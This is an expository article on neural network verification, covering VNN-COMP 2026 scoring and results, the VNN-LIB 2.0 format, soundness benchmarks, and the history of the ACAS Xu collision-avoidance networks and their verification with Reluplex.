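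*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists the problems with this format. Nobody had written down its grammar, so different tools accepted different variants. It covered only one network with one input and one output. A file could not specify whether the numbers were exact reals or the rounded ones that computers use. The format also had no formal definition of the mathematical problem that a file represents, so nobody could prove that a tool solved the right problem.

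In version 2.0, the same property starts with a line giving the version and then continues:

```
(declare-network steering
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 4.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 6.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 5.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 20.0))
```

The declaration gives the network a name, a number type (here 32-bit floating point) and a shape for each input and output. A file can declare several networks and refer to values inside a network's hidden layers. A user can write "equal-to" to state that two declarations refer to the same network, as a monotonicity property requires, or "isomorphic-to" to state that two networks share a structure but have different weights, as they might after retraining.

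Previously, people merged such networks into one ONNX file to verify them. Roy and colleagues object that nobody installs the merged file, and that merging stops the verifier from reusing bounds across copies of the same network. Version 2.0 still requires some workarounds because it supports only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the sines in a power-grid property still have to go into the network.

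ONNX has no formal definition of what a model computes, and it keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore list what a model format must define, such as its number types and the function a model represents, and build VNN-LIB on that list so that a new ONNX release does not require a new version of VNN-LIB. The query file omits the ONNX version, which the tool reads from the model file. Anyone publishing a comparison should record both the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions, which Roy and colleagues say people sometimes forget to do.

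All 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came in both VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0, and four extended benchmarks came only in 2.0. Tools that did not recognise a construct used the 1.0 file instead, if there was one. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 next year.

### Ten points for a right answer, minus 150 for a wrong one

A tool gets 10 points for each correct answer, whether it proves the property or finds a counterexample. It loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing for a timeout, a crash or "unknown". For each benchmark, the organisers divide the tool's total by the best tool's total and multiply by 100. They give no bonus for speed. On the first ACAS Xu instance, PyRAT needed about 2 seconds and NNV 98, and both got 10 points.

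The table works through four published results.

| Tool and benchmark | Correct | Penalised | Points | Best tool's points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum on ACAS Xu | 183 | 1 | 1,830 − 150 = 1,680 | 1,860 | 90.3 |
| nnenum on SafeNLP | 841 | 54 | 8,410 − 8,100 = 310 | 10,800 | 2.9 |
| NeuralSAT on SafeNLP | 963 | 86 | 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270 | 10,800 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN on SoundnessBench | 59 | 1 | 590 − 150 = 440 | 530 | 83.0 |

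One wrong answer cancels 15 right ones, so a tool scores zero when one in 16 of its answers (6.25%) is wrong. On the SafeNLP benchmark, 6.0% of nnenum's answers were wrong, just below that rate, compared with 8.2% of NeuralSAT's. A negative total on a benchmark counts as zero, so wrong answers there can't lower a tool's score on other benchmarks.

The penalty decided third place. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" on those 86 SafeNLP instances, it would have scored 89.2 on the benchmark and finished with 1,814.7 points overall, one point ahead of PyRAT. Someone who only wants to know how many instances each tool can settle would rank the two differently from someone who has to rely on the answers. The heavy penalty seems to me the right default for safety work, but it should be heaviest for false proofs, which VNN-COMP does not distinguish from badly reported counterexamples.

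Agate collected 955 penalties, and its author attributes its poor result partly to a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples (CEs). That bug would inconvenience a user, whereas a false proof could get an unsafe controller approved. The published tables count "incorrect results (or missing CE)" together, so they don't show which kind of error a tool made.

Dividing each tool's points by the best tool's points gives every benchmark the same weight, however many instances it has, so one VGGNet16 instance is worth 5.6 points of the final score and one SafeNLP instance is worth 0.09.

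### Checking a counterexample

Rounding makes counterexamples harder to check. Suppose the steering angle had to stay at or below 16 instead of 20. The largest possible output is exactly 16, at a distance of 6 and an approach angle of 5, so the property would only just hold.

In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that met the constraints within a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, a tool could submit 6.0001 and 5.0001, get an output of 16.0003 and claim a violation. Another tool could prove the original property, and both answers would in principle be correct, because the property holds on the original input region but is false on the slightly larger region that the tolerance allows.

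In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers ignored the output the tool reported and ran the network on that input themselves, with fixed versions of ONNX Runtime and the other software. If the resulting output violated the property without any tolerance, the counterexample was accepted, and any tool that had claimed a proof lost 150 points. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample was not penalised, but the organisers did not use its answer against tools that had claimed a proof.

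Ladner and colleagues contradict themselves on whether such a near miss earns points. They reserve the regular score for exact counterexamples in one sentence and give near misses full points in another. The results for the cruise-control benchmark fit the second rule. α,β-CROWN reported 34 of the 50 instances as true and the other 16 as false, while vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 as false. At least one property therefore counted as both proven and refuted, and no verifier lost points.

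A fixed software environment makes the verdict repeatable but not necessarily correct. Floating-point addition can give different results when the order of the terms changes, so another machine or software version may put a borderline output on the other side of the limit. The organisers acknowledge this and call their rule a compromise.

Rounding matters for proofs too, since many verifiers ignore it. In VNN-LIB 2.0, whoever writes a property can explicitly allow this by choosing a number type called "real". The tool may then treat the network's arithmetic as exact, and the writer accepts that the result may not hold for the rounded version. PyRAT's developers claim that its proofs account for rounding when the tool runs on a CPU.

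*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats the network as a computer program. It evaluates eight general software verifiers on its benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which contains 912 verification problems written in plain C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. A team that has to defend the code running on a real device needs this kind of evidence as well as a VNN-COMP result.

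### The 2026 ranking

The regular track had 24 benchmarks, so the maximum score was 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Instances settled (of 3,373) | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
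| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT also took the first three places in the extended track, with 600, 574 and 478 points out of 600.

The surprise is Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote it to a person's instructions. It combines well-known methods, including several ways of computing bounds, with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new". It had no penalised answers, which is good evidence against gross errors but does not rule out undetected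 false proofs. Bak is also one of the competition's general chairs, so it is good that the instances and scripts are public.

α,β-CROWN finished first, 65.4 points ahead of vibecheck in second place, but more than half of that lead came from 14 of the 3,373 instances. These were in the traffic-sign benchmark, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and vibecheck found 22, a difference worth 38.9 points. The two tools tied on 13 of the 24 benchmarks.

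Lower down the ranking, a tool's place partly depends on how many kinds of network it supports. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, and it entered 11 benchmarks. On those 11 it scored 1,000.5 points, slightly more than third-placed PyRAT's 995.4. For a user whose networks are all of this type, total scores on the relevant benchmarks are more useful than the overall ranking.

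### How a comparison misleads

SuperSimple, the minimal baseline, settled 46% of the regular-track instances on a machine without a GPU. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. Most counterexamples in the regular track are therefore easy to find, and the advanced methods help mainly with proofs. Developers of a new tool should report its results alongside those of a baseline like this one, counting proofs and counterexamples separately.

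The choice of instances can also favour or hurt a particular tool. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, and for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT it removed instances that simple bounds from its own line of research could prove. The team's knowledge of these networks could help its tool, but the filter could hurt it by removing easy points the tool would have won and keeping any instance that is easy for a rival's method but hard for CROWN.

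If the seven benchmarks proposed by α,β-CROWN's own team are left out, α,β-CROWN has full marks on all 17 that remain, and the first four places stay the same. On its team's seven benchmarks, it scored slightly less than vibecheck, 643.9 against 646.1. So there is no sign here that the team's choice of benchmarks gave α,β-CROWN its win. The same check is worth running on any comparison in which a tool's developers also picked the tests.

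Tuning is harder to detect. Developers can choose different settings for each benchmark, and many benchmarks return year after year. NNV's developers say they tailor their approach to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say theirs needs no tuning. The α,β-CROWN team keeps a separate version of its code for the competition and asks people to use the main version for everything else. A user who runs the main version on a new network may get considerably worse results than the ranking suggests. The remedy is to run every tool with its default settings on networks that none of the teams has seen, and to report those results alongside the tuned ones.

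Kaulen and colleagues report that participants in 2025 had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final test sets. This prevents teams from tuning to individual instances, but they can still tune to a familiar family of networks.

The most serious problem is that nobody knows the right answer to most instances. SobolBox cannot prove anything, yet it earned points for 204 properties that it reported as true. It scored 84.4 on ACAS Xu with no penalties. NNV and n2v include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and under the rules, its answers earn the same 10 points as a proof.

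A doubtful claim also changes other tools' scores. Without ACT's unconfirmed answers on ViT, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100 there instead of 61.5. The overall order is the same with or without them, but in a year with closer scores, an unsound tool could change which tool wins.

### Benchmarks with known answers

A benchmark can expose false proofs if its designer knows where the counterexamples are. Most verifiers run an attack before they start proving, so a counterexample that is easy to find only tests the attack. *SoundnessBench* (2024) hides counterexamples by training networks to give wrong answers on inputs chosen in advance, while staying correct and robust on most others. Gradient-based attacks tend to miss these inputs, so the verifier has to go on to its proof stage. The original benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples.

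The 2026 competition used a version with two networks and 60 instances. SuperSimple's attack found no counterexamples, which suggests that they were well hidden. The best tools proved 14 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 others but gave one penalised answer, while vibecheck found 39 and made no mistakes, so vibecheck won the benchmark. NeuralSAT had 27 correct answers and eight penalised ones, which reduced its score to zero. CORA proved the 14 true properties and left the rest open, as a cautious tool should, but earned only 26.4 points.

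In SAT ReLU, a benchmark proposed by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, the correct answer to each instance comes from a random logical formula. The formula is made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. Manino generated 50 formulas that have such an assignment and 50 that do not, with between 2 and 100 variables, and turned each one into a small network.

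The network has one ReLU for each clause and two for each variable, as does the following construction. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all these clause units, so it reaches 1 only if no clause fails. But the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and setting a variable to one half could make the first output reach 1 without a valid true-or-false assignment. The second output therefore adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables x. Each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input that gives a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

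Four tools (α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright) settled all 100 instances correctly. CORA settled 99 and gave one penalised answer. SuperSimple gave 65 correct answers and 14 penalised ones, so its score was zero. NNV and n2v found all 50 counterexamples but did not prove any properties.

The networks in these benchmarks are artificial, so a tool that passes may still have a bug in how it handles, say, transformers. In 2026 the organisers did not yet use the known answers for scoring, but they list this as something to explore. Until they do, even on SAT ReLU a false proof is penalised only if some tool produces a counterexample.

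### Making instances harder

Relusplitter, from Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, addresses the shortage of hard instances. It takes an existing network and property and builds a network that computes the same function but is harder to verify, by replacing ReLUs whose state is certain with ones whose state is uncertain.

The steering network shows how this is possible. Its first unit computes z = 2x + 3y, which ranges from 11 to 27, so the ReLU is always active. Replacing that unit with ReLU(z − 19) − ReLU(19 − z) + 19 gives the same result for every input in the region, but each of the new ReLUs is active for some of those inputs and inactive for others. A verifier that keeps only the ranges of such undecided units would lose the formula 2x + 3y and get the loose upper bound of 22 again.

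The 2026 benchmark had 120 instances based on ACAS Xu and three older image benchmarks, with longer time limits for the altered networks. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 120, NeuralSAT and ACT settled 108 each, PyRAT 94 and SuperSimple 52. The benchmark therefore no longer distinguishes between the best tools, though it still helps to rank mid-level ones. It could also help find bugs, even when the right answer is unknown. The original and altered networks must give the same answer apart from rounding, so a tool that gives different answers has made a mistake on one of them.

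The Challenging Certified Training benchmark uses instances that arose in real work. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties for each of the benchmark's six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out.

Timeouts on even five per cent of the pictures can hide which network is more robust. For changes of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN proved the standard network robust on 66.0% of the pictures and timed out on 6.6%, so the true share lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. For the wider version, it proved 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%, so the true share lies between 60.3% and 74.6%, and either network could be the more robust one.

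Kaulen then sorted the properties by running time and took ten from each network. α,β-CROWN had settled 12 of these within 10 seconds, 12 in 10 to 100 seconds, and 18 in 100 to 1,000 seconds, and had timed out on the other 18. In the competition, with an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN proved 27 properties and refuted 11. Vibecheck proved 22 and also refuted 11, so the two leaders differed only in the number of proofs. NeuralSAT settled 20 in total and PyRAT settled 16. SuperSimple refuted 11 and proved none.

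Kaulen selected the instances by α,β-CROWN's running times, so the benchmark contains many that are hard for α,β-CROWN but none chosen for being hard for other verifiers. This makes α,β-CROWN's lead more convincing than it would be on instances chosen for being hard for another tool. A better design would measure difficulty with several verifiers that work in different ways.

### Proofs that another program can check

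A tool that reports a violation has to submit the input that causes it, while a tool that reports that a property holds submits only a one-word result. Ladner and colleagues name proof production as a longer-term goal. A verifier would then also have to supply a record of its proof that a separate and much simpler program can check.

For the steering network, such a record could consist of just two multipliers, 1 and 2. The output is x + 2y, and the input conditions include x ≤ 6 and y ≤ 5. Multiplying the first condition by 1 and the second by 2, then adding them, gives x + 2y ≤ 16, which rules out any output above 20. The checker can confirm this by multiplying, adding and comparing, without any information about how the verifier found the multipliers.

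When some ReLUs are undecided, the record must also list the splits. The checker confirms that the branches cover every case, then checks one set of multipliers for each branch. A hard instance may have a huge number of branches, so the record can become very large, and producing it takes time the verifier could have spent on other instances.

Checkable proofs would settle most of the doubts about the 2026 results. ACT would need proofs for its 77 extra ViT claims, and SobolBox could no longer earn points for confident guesses. It would matter much less that an AI system wrote most of vibecheck, because users would need to trust only the checker. A competition could also score true properties as confidently as false ones.

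The checker would still need an exact statement of the problem, so Roy and colleagues regard the missing definitions in VNN-LIB 1.0 as an obstacle to proof certificates. A checked proof about real numbers would also not account for rounding in the installed network.

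## Why a collision-avoidance system became the common benchmark

Large commercial aircraft carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby traffic and helps them avoid it. Its planned successor, ACAS X, is a family of systems that includes ACAS Xa for large crewed aircraft and ACAS Xu for unmanned ones. The ACAS Xu decision table was too big for the computers on existing aircraft, so researchers tried replacing it with neural networks, which then had to be verified.

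### A table of 600 million scores

The designers of ACAS X treat collision avoidance as a decision problem under uncertainty. The system chooses an advisory every second, chance affects how both aircraft move, and the sensors measure their positions imperfectly. The technical name for such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. In the model, near mid-air collisions and disruptive alerts both carry penalties. A method called dynamic programming works backwards from later states to earlier ones and gives each advisory a in each state s a score. In its textbook form, the score is

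Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, which is negative for a penalty. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the encounter moves to state s′, and the maximum is the score of the best advisory available there. The score of a left turn therefore accounts for what the system would do afterward.

The horizontal part of ACAS Xu has five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. Seven variables describe an encounter:

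- the distance to the intruder, ρ
- the angle from the aircraft's nose to the intruder, θ
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, ψ
- the aircraft's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation, τ
- the previous advisory

Because the measurements are uncertain, the system looks up several possible states and averages their scores, weighted by how likely each state is. Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 0 and "weak left" scores −1 in a state with a 70% chance, and they score −10 and −2 in a state with a 30% chance. The averages are −3 and −1.3, so the system chooses "weak left", even though "clear of conflict" scores higher in the likelier state. A replacement for the table therefore has to reproduce the scores, not just the best advisory in each state.

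*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it out where the scores changed smoothly made it 180 times smaller, leaving 120 million states with five scores each. Those 600 million numbers take up 2.4 GB at four bytes each. Modern computers can easily hold this much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted something under about 120 MB that would run on older equipment.

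### From the table to 45 networks

Simpler compression methods did not work well enough. Linear regression had a typical error of 17.9, about as large as the spread of the scores. Decision trees of up to 100 MB gave a different advisory from the table's in more than 6% of states. A single neural network with about 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size, and gave a different advisory in 2.02% of states.

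In many states, the two best advisories have nearly equal scores, so a small error by the network can swap them. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised errors more heavily when they lowered the score of the best advisory or raised the score of another. With this penalty, the network matched the table's turning advisories 90–94% of the time, compared with 72–74% with ordinary squared error.

The network was also 50 times slower than looking up a score in the table. An aircraft may have to consider up to 30 intruders and several possible states for each, which can require hundreds of evaluations in one second. Removing connections from the network did not speed it up enough. The solution was to divide the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories, and train a small network on each part. Only one of these networks has to run for each state,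 and the array of networks was 3% faster than the table.

Its first version was less safe, though. Julian and colleagues compared the versions in 10 million simulated encounters. In the table below, a reversal means the system changes the direction of its turn, and a split means it announces "clear of conflict" between two alerts.

| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Splits |
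|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score table | 1.472 | 67.05% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.846 | 56.68% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| With one penalty moved outside the networks | 1.564 | 60.98% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| Also trained with later score adjustments in mind | 1.451 | 65.13% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

The first version of the network had 25% more near-collisions than the table. One cause was a penalty that made the scores jump, because small networks reproduce such jumps badly. Julian and colleagues removed this penalty from the training data and used a formula to add it to the network's output instead. They also adapted the training to "online costs", adjustments that designers make to the scores afterwards to tune the system.

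The final version had slightly fewer near-collisions than the table. If every simulated encounter counts equally, the rates amount to about 1,451 near-collisions for the final version and 1,472 for the table, a gap that could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the networks did about as well as the table. The final version also used a formula and a set of adjustments, so a proof about one network would not cover the whole system.

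The benchmark networks also differ slightly from the ones in this table. Katz and colleagues describe theirs as an early prototype. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, while the small networks of Julian and colleagues have 45 units per layer. The lowest score marks the best advisory in the benchmark, whereas Julian and colleagues use the highest. Each benchmark network takes the first five variables as inputs, outputs five scores, and has 13,305 parameters. The 45 networks together have just under 600,000 parameters.

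### One property in full

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Some prohibit unnecessary turns, some require the same advice throughout a region, and some rule out strong turns when the aircraft have plenty of vertical separation. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching. Its input conditions are:

- 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians
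- ψ ≥ 3.10 radians
- own speed ≥ 980 feet per second
- intruder's speed ≥ 960 feet per second

The output condition is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, so the network must advise a turn.

This situation is an emergency for a pilot. The intruder is about 500 metres away, within 3.4 degrees of the nose, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. Both aircraft are flying at at least 569 knots, so they are closing at more than 1,900 feet per second and are less than a second apart. Even if the aircraft could start a strong turn instantly, it would move only about 20 feet sideways in that time. A network that advised "clear of conflict" here would be badly wrong, but a network that passes this test may still have given its warning far too late.

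The angle ψ runs from −π to π, and an exactly head-on intruder has ψ = π. The condition ψ ≥ 3.10 therefore includes headings up to 2.4 degrees to one side of head-on but excludes those to the other side, where ψ jumps to about −3.14. The proof also leaves out encounters that, for the pilot, are nearly mirror images of the ones it covers.

In VNN-LIB 2.0, which Roy and colleagues define, the property could look like this after the version line:

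```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X float32 [5])
  (declare-output Y float32 [5]))
(assert (>= X[0] 1500.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1800.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -0.06))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.06))
(assert (>= X[2] 3.10))
(assert (<= X[2] 3.141592))
(assert (>= X[3] 980.0))
(assert (<= X[3] 1200.0))
(assert (>= X[4] 960.0))
(assert (<= X[4] 1200.0))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[2]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[3]))
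(assert (<= Y[0] Y[4]))
```

Y[0] is the score for "clear of conflict", and the last four lines describe the violation, in which no other advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict". The upper limits on ψ and the speeds come from the ranges in Katz and colleagues' other properties, not from their statement of property 3.

This version uses feet and radians for readability. Julian and colleagues rescaled their inputs before training by subtracting the mean and dividing by the range, and the benchmark networks presumably need scaled inputs too. Anyone who writes a new property for these networks has to convert every bound to the scaled units, because otherwise a verifier can prove the property for the wrong region. Scaling probably also explains why properties 1 and 2 use a distance of 55,947.691 feet, which may be a round number in the network's scaled units.

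### Ten days of computing in 2017

Before Reluplex, verifiers designed for neural networks could handle only very small ones, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues first tried general-purpose solvers on two ACAS Xu networks, using eight easy queries about whether one output could reach a given value, with a limit of four hours for each. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and the optimisation program Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds for each.

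Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, whose values can temporarily violate the ReLU relationship. For example, it can check whether a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between 0 and 1, can output at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero, then raises the network's output to 0.5 and the first ReLU's output with it, which keeps the linear equations satisfied. That ReLU's input is still zero, which is inconsistent with its output, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5, and x rises with it. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found the solution x = 0.5 without splitting the problem into an active and an inactive case.

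On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex split on a ReLU only after correcting it five times. Once it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined the states of all the others, so it avoided most of the 2^300 possible cases.

The table gives the results for all ten properties.

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 true, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
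| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is not the worst option | 36 | 1 true, 35 false | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: advise a turn | 42 | 42 true | 8 hours |
| 4 | Slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: advise a turn | 42 | 42 true | 3 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: advise strong right | 1 | True | 5 hours |
| 6 | Intruder far away: advise "clear of conflict" | 1 | True | 50 hours |
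| 7 | Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previously weak left: advise weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| 9 | Intruder near, previously weak right: advise strong left | 1 | True | 28 hours |
| 10 | Intruder far away, previously strong left: advise "clear of conflict" | 1 | True | 6 hours |

Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 cases in about ten days of computing time, proving 130 and finding counterexamples to 36. The times ranged from an average of five minutes per network for property 4 to more than two days for property 6.

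Most of the counterexamples came from a flawed requirement rather than dangerous networks. Thirty-five violated property 2, but Katz and colleagues later decided that this behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so a network that has just advised a turn may give "clear of conflict" a poor score even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8, however, was a real discrepancy with the score table. Simulations had already suggested the problem, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network.

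Reluplex also tested local robustness around five arbitrary inputs to one network, and the size of the region greatly affected how long a proof took. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 could not alter the advisory, and about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. These tests are not part of the VNN-COMP benchmark.

Reluplex used rounded arithmetic to save time, which weakens the 2017 proofs. It regularly checked the accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues say this does not guarantee soundness.

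### All 186 instances in under six hours

VNN-COMP uses the same ten properties but tests some of them on a few more networks. Following later work by the original team, properties 1 to 4 now apply to all 45 networks, while properties 5 to 10 apply to one network each. This makes 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT settled all of them in 2026, finding 139 true and 47 false.

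Even a tool that used its full 116 seconds on every instance would finish in just under six hours, compared with the earlier ten days and five timeouts. Some of the improvement comes from better hardware, since all three tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor, but a faster computer alone would not explain why all the old timeouts disappeared.

Most instances take much less time than the limit. In the 2025 results from Kaulen and colleagues, six tools took 2.9 to 61.5 seconds to prove one of the harder properties. The slowest of them proved the neighbouring properties in one to four seconds each, so a single difficult instance can account for most of a tool's total time.

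The 15 extra instances make the number of false properties harder to interpret. Katz and colleagues had deliberately left them out. They did not apply property 2 to the nine networks whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict". They also did not apply property 3 or 4 to the three of those networks for which vertical separation would last at least another minute, presumably because no turn may be needed then.

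The 2026 tools found 11 more false properties than Reluplex did. If the 2017 answers were right, the five old timeouts can account for at most five of these, so at least six come from the added instances. A counterexample in an added instance is a good test of a verifier, but it is not evidence of a fault in the network, because the properties were never claimed to hold in those cases. Quoting "47 violations in ACAS Xu" as a safety finding is therefore a misreading of the benchmark.

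ACAS Xu is no longer useful for ranking the best tools, because nine of the 13 entrants settled at least 95% of the instances, and the minimal baseline SuperSimple settled half without any splitting. But it has become useful for finding bugs. Three different verifiers agree on every instance, so if a new tool disagrees with them, the mistake is probably in the new tool. In 2026, ACT had three penalised answers on this benchmark, nnenum had one and Agate had 46.

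### Comparing two inputs or two networks

Two new benchmarks in 2026 use ACAS Xu to test properties that VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express directly. The "monotonic" benchmark has 50 instances and 31 networks, and the "isomorphic" benchmark has 50 instances and 50 networks. Both are available only in VNN-LIB 2.0, and their time limits average about 100 seconds per instance. Ladner and colleagues had not received descriptions of either benchmark, so the exact properties remain undocumented, but the names and the new format indicate their general type.

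A monotonicity property for ACAS Xu might require that moving the intruder further away, with everything else unchanged, never makes "clear of conflict" look worse. A violation of this rule could look like this:

```
(declare-network near
  (declare-input A float32 [5])
  (declare-output P float32 [5]))
(declare-network far (equal-to near)
  (declare-input B float32 [5])
  (declare-output Q float32 [5]))
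(assert (>= B[0] A[0]))
(assert (== B[1] A[1]))
(assert (== B[2] A[2]))
(assert (== B[3] A[3]))
(assert (== B[4] A[4]))
(assert (> Q[0] P[0]))
```

A complete file would also limit the inputs to a region. The last line describes a higher score for "clear of conflict" at the greater distance, and a higher score is worse in the benchmark networks. This example is an illustration, and actual instances may concern other inputs or outputs.

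An isomorphism property compares two networks of the same structure. An engineer who has retrained a network, say to fix the fault that Reluplex found with property 8, could use one to check whether the old and new networks give similar scores everywhere outside the region that needed fixing. The original 45 networks all have the same structure, so they can also be compared with each other. The benchmark lists 50 networks, so it either includes some outside the original 45 or counts pairs.

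Both kinds of property double the number of ReLUs, from 300 to 600. Katz and colleagues tried something similar in 2017, checking whether nearby inputs always produce similar scores across the whole input space. They managed this only for small networks and left larger ones for future work.

A good verifier can use the relation between the two runs. If it bounds each run separately, it loses the information that four of the five inputs are equal, just as interval arithmetic did with the shared inputs in the small steering network. PyRAT's developers say its method keeps track of such relations between inputs and networks.

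Judging by the 2026 scores, these benchmarks seem hard but manageable. α,β-CROWN had the most points on both, with full marks in the extended track. CORA entered only these two of the track's benchmarks and scored 158 out of 200.

### Why researchers took it up

The benchmark's origins gave it an early advantage. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who worked on compressing the table, also co-wrote the Reluplex paper, so people who understood collision avoidance could help write the requirements, and verifier developers got networks with a practical purpose. Katz and colleagues also published their program and experiments online, so other developers could run the same cases and compare their times.

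Five inputs are few enough for a verifier to split the input region, and each has a physical meaning. An engineer can draw the two aircraft in a counterexample and see whether the advice is bad. Counterexamples for image classifiers are much harder to judge because they often look the same as the original image. For the collision-avoidance system, an engineer can also fix three inputs and plot the advisory for every position of the intruder, which makes regions with odd advisories easy to spot.

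The score table also helped, because researchers could compare the networks with it. Most image classifiers have no reference except the labels on individual pictures. The table has scores for 120 million states, and Katz and colleagues could tell that the counterexample to property 8 was a real discrepancy because the network and the table disagreed. The table is not a perfect standard, though. Julian and colleagues had to revise an early version because it produced too many split alerts.

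Replacing the table with networks also created a need for verification. The system looks up the nearest entry in the table, so a computer can check a property by going through every relevant entry. A network computes a separate answer for each point between those entries, so checking the entries alone is not enough. Katz and colleagues note that earlier testing of the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which they considered insufficient to rule out faults in a network.

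The problems were also the right difficulty for a benchmark. The networks were too large for the general-purpose solvers of 2017 but small enough for a specialised one. Reluplex took minutes on some cases and days on others, and it timed out on five. A new verifier could therefore show progress by running faster or by solving a case that had timed out.

Researchers probably kept using ACAS Xu largely out of habit. Once several tools had published results on it, the developer of a new tool needed ACAS Xu results for comparison, even if another network would have been a better test. The small input size also became a limitation, because success at splitting five inputs is weak evidence of how a verifier will do on images.

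### Who adopted it

Researchers began using ACAS Xu as a benchmark one paper at a time, without a formal decision by a standards body. VNN-COMP then made it part of a yearly comparison, with standard file formats from 2021.

Since 2024, toolmakers have voted on which benchmarks belong in the regular track. In 2026 they voted ACAS Xu into it, and all 13 tools have results on it, which is true of only two other regular benchmarks, SafeNLP and SAT ReLU. Toolmakers have thus adopted ACAS Xu, but as a test for their own programs rather than a standard for aircraft safety.

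The standards involved, such as VNN-LIB, are for files and can be used with any network without using ACAS Xu. The collision-avoidance system has a separate standards process. Julian and colleagues expected ACAS Xa to become the next international standard for large aircraft, but that system uses score tables, and approving a table would not mean approving the 45 networks.

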